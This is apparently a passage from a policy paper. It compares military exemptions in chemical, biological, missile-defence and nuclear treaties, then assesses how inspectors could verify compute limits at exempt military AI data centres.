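Some faults may not be fixable by any permitted method. In 1960, Los Alamos could specify a safe version of a weapon that was about to enter production, but without testing it could not know how powerful that version would be. The weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed. A ministry with an unsafe model should likewise take it out of service or keep it away from sensitive networks. The agreement should state this duty explicitly, because the last of Clinton's safeguards suggests leaving the treaty and building a replacement instead.

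## Permitted military purposes in chemical, biological, missile-defence and nuclear agreements

President Clinton's safeguards were conditions that an American government set for itself. Four arms-control regimes, covering chemical weapons, biological weapons, missile defence and nuclear material, instead define the permitted military work in a treaty or in the standard inspection agreement that goes with it. The chemical treaty limits this work in kilograms and litres, while the biological treaty sets no numerical limits.

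### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts toxic chemicals by purpose because industry uses some of them, such as chlorine and phosgene, in huge amounts. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The list of "purposes not prohibited", reproduced by India's treaty office, NACWC, includes industry, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

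For the most dangerous chemicals, a permitted purpose is not enough. The Convention puts nerve agents such as sarin and VX in a list called Schedule 1. They have few civilian uses, but armies want small amounts to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the text published by the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, sets these limits:

- A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may acquire at most one tonne in a year.
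- It may run one "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and all the vessels above five litres may not exceed 500 litres together.
- One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.
- Sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these purposes need not declare it, but this does not apply to protective work.

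The last rule reverses the usual military exemption. A defence laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin to test gas masks must tell the inspectorate, while a university chemist who makes the same amount for medical research does not have to.

The vessel limits are meant to slow down a state that decides to cheat. Even if every vessel yielded its full volume of pure agent, which no real process does, a batch would be about half a tonne. Two batches would use up the yearly allowance, so the vessel limits alone do not enforce it. But Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined, and a facility of this size would need 80,000 batches to make that much.

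A state that plans a small-scale facility must tell the inspectorate in advance (OPCW 2020). For a new facility, the state must give at least 180 days' notice, with the location and a technical description. Inspectors then visit and may install monitoring instruments. States also report each year on their national programmes to protect against chemical weapons.

The Convention's record is good, with some serious exceptions. Its parties have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of weapons they declared, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. No public evidence shows that a state has made weapons at a declared Schedule 1 facility. The known breaches involved other chemicals or other places. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined and declared its stocks. They also found that Syrian forces had dropped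 chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that the Convention sets no limit on its quantity.

In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack would have been illegal with any chemical, but Schedule 1 did not list Novichoks, so laboratories did not have to declare making them under the Schedule 1 rules, and the agents did not count towards the one-tonne limit. In 2019 the parties added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first time they had amended the lists since the Convention entered into force.

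Governments also disagreed about the meaning of the law-enforcement purpose, which had no small, inspected allowance attached to it. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. The parties argued for nearly two decades before deciding, by a vote in December 2021, that police use of such drugs in aerosol form is inconsistent with the Convention.

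If a halt on AI training copied the Schedule 1 rules, each defence ministry would be allowed one declared training site with a fixed amount of hardware. The ministry would also have to report small runs that others may do unannounced, such as those below 10²² operations in the MIRI draft. That seems a fair condition for being allowed to do larger runs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne ceiling would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. It works because a war with nerve gas would use many tonnes, so a state that keeps to the ceiling cannot fight one. Smaller attacks remain possible, and a few grams were enough for the Salisbury poisoning. A ministry that wants a frontier model also needs very little, because it can train one and then copy it as often as it likes. An AI ceiling would therefore have to be low enough to prevent the first dangerous model.

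### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose alone. Each party promises never to develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins unless it can justify their type and amount by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance with vaccines.) The definition came after American and British research had shown that germs could spread through the air. According to NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), this discovery led people to see biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction.

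FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes that the article containing this promise never mentions research, offensive or defensive. A state may therefore study any germ and keep whatever quantity it can justify. The Convention also has no inspectorate. Parties may complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes, but NTI says the lack of an implementing body has allowed "blatant violations".

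Even honest defensive research on biological weapons looks alarming, because an attacker would start in the same way. To test whether a vaccine protects people who breathe in anthrax, scientists have to grow anthrax, turn it into a fine mist and expose animals to it. A limit on quantity would help less than it does for chemicals, since germs multiply. One gram of bacteria becomes a tonne after twenty doublings, and many species can double in under an hour with enough food and large enough tanks.

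The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty, but it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Thousands of scientists and technicians there secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the plant.

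Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to further visits, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement broke down within a few years. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites at the end of 1991.

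American projects of the following decade show how hard it is to apply a purpose test, even to a government that probably means well. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three of them. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested them without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do so, and had made harmless bacteria in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, because the strain might defeat the American vaccine.

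The government said all three projects were defensive, but it had left them out of the annual declarations that parties exchange to build confidence, and its own officials had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. Six weeks earlier, partly to protect the secrets of its biodefence programme, it had also rejected a draft protocol that would have created inspections.

*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) describes a wide grey area between banned and permitted work. It warns that some American threat assessment, in which scientists study a germ's potential as a weapon to develop countermeasures, might breach the Convention and encourage "defensive" programmes abroad. Permitted stocks can also be misused at home. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans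 in autumn 2001, although a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

A defence ministry that trains an AI model to protect its networks would raise the same difficulty. A model that can find flaws in the ministry's software can also find them in an enemy's, since both may well use the same operating systems. If a halt allowed training for "protective" purposes but provided no inspectors, a ministry could easily write a justification for its training. Rivals would have to guess whether the purpose was really protective, and Alibek's mistake suggests that they would guess badly.

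The production of frontier AI models is easier to control than that of germs, which can be grown overnight from a stored sample. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a limit on equipment can work, as it can for chemical production. The finished weights are more like germs, because a single stolen copy can be used to make any number of others.

### Missile defence

In Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The article did not mention research, because satellites could not monitor work inside a laboratory. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, therefore told the Senate that the ban on development began at field testing of a prototype. The treaty allowed each side to have fixed land-based defences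 at two sites (one after 1974), and to develop and test such systems at agreed ranges.

This left room for a very large research programme. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to stop nuclear missiles with weapons that might include lasers in orbit. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on television a new, "broad" interpretation of the treaty. According to an FAS chronology, it allowed the United States to develop and test, but not deploy, space-based and mobile defences that used "other physical principles", such as lasers and particle beams. The traditional "narrow" interpretation also prohibited developing and testing them.

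Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V therefore banned only space-based versions of the technology of 1972. He held that a statement attached to the treaty covered future technologies and required the two sides only to discuss limits on them. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that "currently" introduced a list of examples, that Article V covered every space-based system, whatever its technology, and that the attached statement concerned only fixed defences on land.

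In a series of speeches in 1987, Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argued against Sofaer's broad reading of the treaty. Nunn examined what the Nixon administration had told senators before they approved the treaty, how the two countries had behaved since, and the negotiating record. The administration's statements to senators mattered most to the argument, because the Senate's consent would mean little if officials could win it with one reading and a later president could adopt another. Sofaer maintained that the text and the negotiating history fully justified the broad reading. But the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that some Nixon officials had implied the narrow reading before ratification, and that both countries had followed it for fifteen years.

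Supporters of SDI had a reasonable complaint. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defends the broad reading, argues that a government has to investigate new technologies before it can judge what they can do, and that the narrow reading was preventing scientists from building on early breakthroughs. Any ban that exempts research will eventually produce this complaint, because successful research creates something to test.

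The broad reading never governed an American test programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, Smith complained that it would gut the treaty, and many European allies opposed it. Within weeks Secretary of State George Shultz promised to keep to the narrow reading, which he said allowed the tests the United States had planned, though he insisted that the broad one was justified. A year later, at Reykjavik, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts but failed, largely because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years. From the end of 1987 Congress funded the programme on conditions that ruled out tests under the broad reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, by which time the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

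The Soviet Union strained a different exception. The treaty restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can guide interceptors. The restriction applied to radars for which

average power in watts × antenna area in square metres > 3,000,000

but it exempted those that tracked objects in space. Radars that gave early warning of missiles had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said that it tracked spacecraft. Its position and the direction it faced suggested an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then tore it down. The claim about purpose had bought six years, but no official could hide where the building stood.

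A halt would be open to an argument like Sofaer's if it defined training by the methods in use when it was written. Scher and colleagues define training as computation that optimises a model's parameters. If a defence laboratory found a way to make a system much more capable by adding to a store of notes it consults, without changing its parameters, the laboratory's lawyers could argue that the halt did not cover the work, and they might be right on the text. A clause expressly covering future methods would help, as would an agreed record of what the parties meant.

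The restraint on SDI also came largely from within the United States, where a senator had access to the negotiating record and Congress controlled the money. China has no comparable legislature, and even US senators would have less to study in a classified AI programme than in a treaty they had debated in public. The other parties would need a way to contest a new interpretation of the agreement before a laboratory acted on it.

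### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that uranium for power stations does not end up in bombs. The treaty forbids these states to make nuclear explosives but does not forbid other military uses, mainly submarine propulsion. A committee of the IAEA's board dealt with this gap when it drafted the standard inspection agreement, in paragraph 14 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. VCDNP (2023), a study from a research centre in Vienna, traces how the committee did so.

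Paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. The state must first tell the IAEA what the activity is, show that it would not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and promise not to make explosives with the material while it is outside inspection. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use, for instance when spent fuel goes into storage.

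The IAEA's role is deliberately small. It must agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and may not ask for classified knowledge of it. Paragraph 14 also sets no limit on the quantity of material exempted, so the exemption for a large submarine fleet could cover enough uranium for many bombs.

No state has yet used the procedure. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the plan two years later. Three countries are now pursuing them. Australia intends to acquire eight under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) reports that Australia was still discussing an arrangement with the IAEA in June 2026. The partners promise that inspectors will be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared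 material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity. The IAEA already visits relevant sites and takes environmental samples. When the arrangement is ready, the IAEA's director general will send it to the agency's board "for appropriate action", which does not specify whether the board can refuse it.

Brazil is negotiating "special procedures" under a similar article in its own agreement, which also involves Argentina. It told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Brazil (2026) told the NPT's review conference in May that consultations had continued regularly since 2022 and that the submarine would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. The negotiators have time, since the submarine's launch is planned for 2037, according to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants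 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*.

South Korea joined them in 2025. *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (이, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it told the IAEA that it too wanted an Article 14 arrangement. In its first report on the plan, in November, the IAEA said it was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation so far. The technical talks will continue in 2027.

Governments disagree about whether the allowance for naval propulsion is a loophole. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) argues that the NPT's drafters foresaw this use, and the history of paragraph 14 supports that claim. China has repeatedly put the transfer of AUKUS nuclear material on the board's agenda, over the partners' objections. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, contends that the three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the inspection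 system and involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb could take as little as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a thousand kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent would be enough for about 37 bombs. Naval propulsion can therefore be dangerous even though the drafters foresaw it.

The Australian case is also safer than paragraph 14 requires. Britain and the United States plan to supply the reactors as sealed, welded units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Because these conditions come from the partners, a state that made its own fuel could ask to use paragraph 14 without them. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to develop naval nuclear propulsion in the future.

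The AI equivalent of paragraph 14 would be a rule that exempts military chips from inspection but still forbids a defence ministry to train large models on them. A ministry that wanted to run an existing model on intercepted messages could tell the inspectorate how many chips it was withdrawing from inspection, promise not to train with them and agree on a date for returning them. The other parties would learn the size of the exempt programme without seeing the messages.

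But this procedure suits uranium much better than chips. Fuel inside a welded reactor is hard to remove, and inspectors can measure how much is there when it returns. Engineers can switch a cluster from running a model to training one in minutes, so the cluster could complete the ministry's twelve-day run and return to inspection with nothing missing. If negotiators used this procedure for chips, they would have to add the limit on quantity that paragraph 14 lacks, or keep some instrument on the chips while they were outside inspection.

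### Which limits kept the exemptions small

| Agreement | Quantity | Place | Purpose | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One tonne per state; 10 kg a year at a second protective site | Declared sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective, for Schedule 1 | Visits and instruments |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No figure | No limit | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful | None |
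| ABM Treaty | Limits on launchers and radar power | Agreed test ranges; early-warning radars on the border | Space tracking, for large radars | Satellites |
| Paragraph 14 | Reported, with no ceiling | No limit | Military use other than explosives | Suspended during the use |

All of these agreements include some test of purpose, so having one cannot explain why some exemptions stayed small. A purpose test is still useful for covering what a list omits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it made the Salisbury poisoning illegal even though the nerve agent was not on the convention's lists of chemicals at the time. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no quantity limits or inspectors to back up its purpose test, so the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat could pass as a vaccine maker for about fifteen years.

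The chemical treaty's quantity limits and inspections were effective mostly in combination. An inspector who finds a 300-litre vessel at a small-scale facility has found a breach, whatever the chemists intended. Without such limits, inspectors would have had to judge intentions, as the visitors to Biopreparat did, and limits that nobody inspected would have depended on each state's honesty. Rules about location were most useful when outsiders could not enter a site, as with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. They would be less useful for AI, because a data centre's location does not reveal what its chips are doing.

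The chemical weapons agreement is the best model of the four for a narrow exemption, but it may owe much of its success to weak demand. By the 1990s the major powers saw little military value in nerve gas, and most were glad to give it up. By contrast, the Soviet leaders who approved Biopreparat wanted germ weapons, and Reagan wanted missile defence. Governments that badly wanted a prohibited system hid the work, reinterpreted the treaty or eventually withdrew. A defence ministry's interest in frontier AI is likely to be closer to Reagan's interest in missile defence than to any government's recent interest in nerve gas, so the ceilings and inspections used for chemical weapons would come under much greater strain if applied to AI.

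## How an exempt site could be checked without exposing its secrets

Inspectors at a military data centre need to know whether its chips have trained a model larger than the rules allow. The ministry that owns the chips wants inspectors to learn that without learning anything about its data, targets or code. These two needs are Coe and Vaynman's transparency and security requirements, applied to a single building.

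Suppose the ministry has a classified centre with 5,000 H100 chips and declares that the chips only run existing models for its analysts. At half their peak speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in under five days and finish the ministry's larger model in 23 days. Inspectors looking for a run at the limit would be looking for only about 1.3 per cent of what the centre can do in a year.

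*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three things inspectors have to establish: that the declared work is genuine and permitted, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state has no large hidden cluster. It describes six "layers" of evidence (records made by the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), each of which might eventually be sufficient on its own. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones still need a good deal of research. The paper also considers thousands of chips working for several months, which is a much larger run than one lasting five days.

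### Two precedents

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including a military base. The host must let the inspectors in, but it may manage their access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. It can have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the treaty was signed, but no party has requested a real one, so nobody knows how well managed access works against a host that is hiding a violation.

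Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) had to stay outside the missile plants. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the plant at Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. For 13 years they checked departing vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk, the Americans could X-ray part of a missile in its canister and look inside a few canisters each year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that, for missiles already at their bases, inspectors used a neutron detector that could tell the two types apart by their warheads.

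Inspectors checking a halt need to know whether chips are training, and several experiments in 2026 suggest that instruments can help them find out. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no physical test comparable to those in arms control, since nobody can measure whether a model will prove harmful. They are right about harm, but whether chips are training is an easier question. Gate inspections are harder to copy from arms control, because a missile stage is several metres long and a finished model fits on a drive that can be carried in a pocket.

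### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors can count the chips, record their serial numbers, seal the server cases and install cameras that show signs of tampering. They don't have to open every case. If one server in twenty differed from the declaration, a random check of 60 would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Baker and colleagues also propose comparing the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

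Counting the chips at the site shows how much computing power the ministry has there, but not what the chips are computing, unless they are sealed and switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and treats cutting the power as the fallback when every other method leaves doubt.

### Watching power and heat

In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole site's electricity supply. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms a day. It caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day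 against the best disguise the researchers tried. No one has yet tested it at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set it off.

Sensors closer to the chips identify workloads more accurately. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training a model from using one and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models.

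The test closest to the ministry's case is in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026). The test first recorded an H200's supply current while it did only its declared work, which was answering requests and standing idle, and then flagged any readings that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second training samples, and it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

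At that rate, 5,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 570 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms together for hours, since a run at the limit would occupy the whole centre for nearly five days or 500 chips for about seven weeks. They would have to witness the original recordings and repeat them on several days, because a monitor based on recordings from one session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. They should also run a known training job now and then to check that the monitor still works. An alarm would show only that a chip had done undeclared work, which could be something other than AI training, such as weather forecasting.

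The pattern of a site's energy use is more informative than the total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could not rule out. On an Nvidia A100, the amount exceeded the chip's declared capacity. It fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could re-run the declared work under observed conditions. For the ministry's centre, 5.9 per cent of a year's peak capacity is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train nine models at the limit.

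Heat is mainly useful as a check on the electricity meter. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the load on the cooling system should match the meter's reading.

These instruments can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's structure, its weights and even users' text. In their own test, keeping only one reading in 256 hardly reduced accuracy, so the parties could agree on a slower probe. They could also analyse the readings on site and send out only the alarms. Even a simple meter on the site's power supply would show when the analysts were unusually busy, and a rival might guess that an operation was coming.

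### Limiting the speed between chips

Inspectors could slow down the links between servers and leave the eight chips inside each server connected at full speed. This would hinder training one model across many servers, because each group of chips holds a copy and the groups have to keep combining their changes. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of changes is about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a link that carries one gigabit a second. A thousand-word answer from the model takes well under a millisecond to send over the same link. Eight H100s have enough memory to run that model at one byte per parameter, but on their own they would need about eight years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

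Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include limits on the network connections between servers. Inspectors would see cables and switch settings but no data, so this is probably the least intrusive method for a ministry that only wants to run old models. The drawback is that any model too big for one server would run more slowly.

The limit does not detect training inside a single server, where eight chips could, in about ten months, exceed the MIRI draft's lower limit for further training of an old model. It would also need regular revision. Baker and colleagues note the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters, which suggests training may come to need less communication.

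### Re-running declared work

The ministry could log every request its analysts make and every answer they receive. Inspectors would choose some requests at random, and a separate computer would rerun the declared model on them to see whether it gives the same answers. Both sides have to trust this computer, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and guard it while the host guards the room and controls what leaves it. Inspectors might learn only "pass" or "fail". Small random differences between machines complicate the comparison, but Baker and colleagues expect that engineers can control them with little overhead when a model is only answering requests.

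A pass confirms that the declared model produced the declared answers, but the site could still have done other work. The ministry would also have to keep a complete archive of its analysts' questions and feed some of them into hardware that a rival provided. A long trial on harmless data might make this easier to accept.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would help inspectors detect false records in such an archive. All traffic in and out of the data centre would pass through the device, and inspectors would receive only hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The host could check its own copy of the signal to confirm that nothing else was leaving. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash to be re-run in a protected facility. The paper calculates that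 if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

This is similar to the gate at Votkinsk because it controls what leaves without monitoring the work inside. A secretly trained model could exist in the building, but analysts elsewhere could hardly use it without creating records that would fail the re-run. Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

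### Records signed by the chips

Inspectors could also check a site's work through signed certificates, without seeing its data. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could sign a certificate for each result stating which model and code produced it. Developers have released a limited version of this system, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried related technology in a pilot for confidential safety tests.

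Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent method in principle, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the underlying technology. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust a chip designed by Nvidia, and American inspectors one designed by Huawei. At $30,000 per chip, replacing four million H100s with better chips would cost about $120 billion. Replacing the ministry's 5,000 would cost $150 million, which a defence budget could afford if suitable chips existed.

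### Talking to the staff

Interviews and protected reporting need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand, so an engineer could say whether the centre had trained a model but wouldn't have to discuss what the analysts read.

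It is uncertain how much staff reports would reveal about a military site. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a large project has many potential informants. A classified project may have fewer, all of them vetted for loyalty, and AI agents are taking over some of their work. The absence of reports is therefore only weak evidence that no violation occurred. A single credible report could still justify a much closer inspection.

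### What inspectors could conclude about the 5,000 chips

| Claim to confirm | Supporting evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The centre has 5,000 chips | Count, serial numbers, seals and cameras | Chips at other sites |
| They have not trained a large model together | Slow links between servers; site power meter | The meter's results come from simulation |
| Each chip did only its declared work | Probes compared with witnessed recordings | Tested on one chip running one small model |
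| The answers came from existing models | Random re-runs; signed records | No trusted computer, gateway or sufficiently secure chip is ready |
| Nobody ordered any training | Interviews and protected reporting | Loyalty and secrecy among a small staff |

With existing methods, inspectors could count the chips, slow the links, install a meter and interview the staff. If the results of all four matched the declaration, they could reasonably conclude that the centre had not used most of its chips for a forbidden run. They could not rule out a small amount of further training inside a few servers. The probes might detect such training, but someone first has to test them on hundreds of chips serving many models at once.

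The ministry could still use an old model for AI research, and inspectors could detect this only from the requests sent to the model. A program on the trusted computer could sort the sampled requests and report only whether any were about AI research. The ministry would have to accept the program, and the inspectors would have to trust its results.

A clean result at one site also doesn't show that the rest of the country is complying. The centre draws roughly 5 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, so they could miss another centre this size. They also cite Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to known companies. Another 5,000 chips could easily be among the remaining 4.5 million.

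The parties would also have to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The MIRI draft, which allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, would require the chips to be switched off. A rule like the chemical treaty's would give the host a chance to avoid that by offering other evidence. For example, a ministry that refused probes on its chips could accept slower links or more re-runs instead. It would have a strong reason to offer something, because its analysts would otherwise lose their model.

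## Compute ceilings for declared military programmes

A compute ceiling would give inspectors at a military site a number to check, as the one-tonne limit does for nerve agents. Nobody appears to have published a numerical allowance for a declared military AI programme. Koopmanschap and Barten list the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements, and none is such an allowance. Negotiators would have to build one from general ideas about limiting computation and older military limits, such as those on nuclear tests and warships.

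### Chips, years and runs

An agreement could limit the chips a programme has installed, the operations it performs in a year or the operations in any one training run.

Chips are the easiest of these to count, but a chip limit controls only how fast a programme can compute. At 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year. GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Belfield, so a defence ministry with 1,000 chips and no other restriction could match it in under eight months. If negotiators relied on a chip limit alone, they would have to set it at about 32 chips to keep a year-long run below 10²⁴ operations. That many chips could run four copies of a model with 500 billion parameters, but would probably be too few for an intelligence service.

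A yearly ceiling limits total compute but lets the ministry use all of it on one model, or combine two years' allowances in a run that spans the new year. Enforcing the ceiling also requires a way to measure compute use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that are not yet good enough for a treaty. Inspectors could instead seal the chips after an agreed number of days. A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would allow 1,000 chips to run for about 58 days at 50 per cent utilisation, though a ministry with better engineers would get more computation from them in that time.

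A ceiling on each run limits the resulting model most directly, but it leaves the number of runs open. In a year, 1,000 chips could complete 31 runs of 10²⁴ operations, which researchers could use to find better training methods. The ministry could also train a model up to the limit, save it and start a new run from the saved copy. Scher and colleagues do not specify in the definitions they drafted whether the operations from successive runs on one model are added together. A workable ceiling would have to apply to the total operations used to train a model across all runs.

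### Why the limit has to fall

If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a run limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to keep capability constant. The table also shows a case in which algorithms improve at half the usual pace, the rate assumed earlier for an exempt programme with a fixed stock of chips.

| Years since the start | Run limit, usual algorithmic progress | Run limit, half the usual pace |
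|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6.4 × 10²² |

At the usual pace, the limit would drop below 10²², the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, in the fifth year. A falling ceiling therefore cannot work for long unless the agreement also slows research.

Automatic yearly cuts would be easier to sustain than repeated negotiations, because a state that wanted to keep the old limit would need the others' consent. Finke instead expects the limit to rise in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. The parties could combine the two by cutting the limit each year until they agree that a condition for raising it has been met. But the right size for a cut depends partly on what the ministry's researchers have discovered in secret, so the other parties would probably underestimate how large it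 should be.

Lower limits also make cheating at undeclared sites easier. A hidden site needs about 32 chips to perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, but only four to perform 1.1 × 10²³. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails first, while monitoring declared sites remains possible but costs more.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

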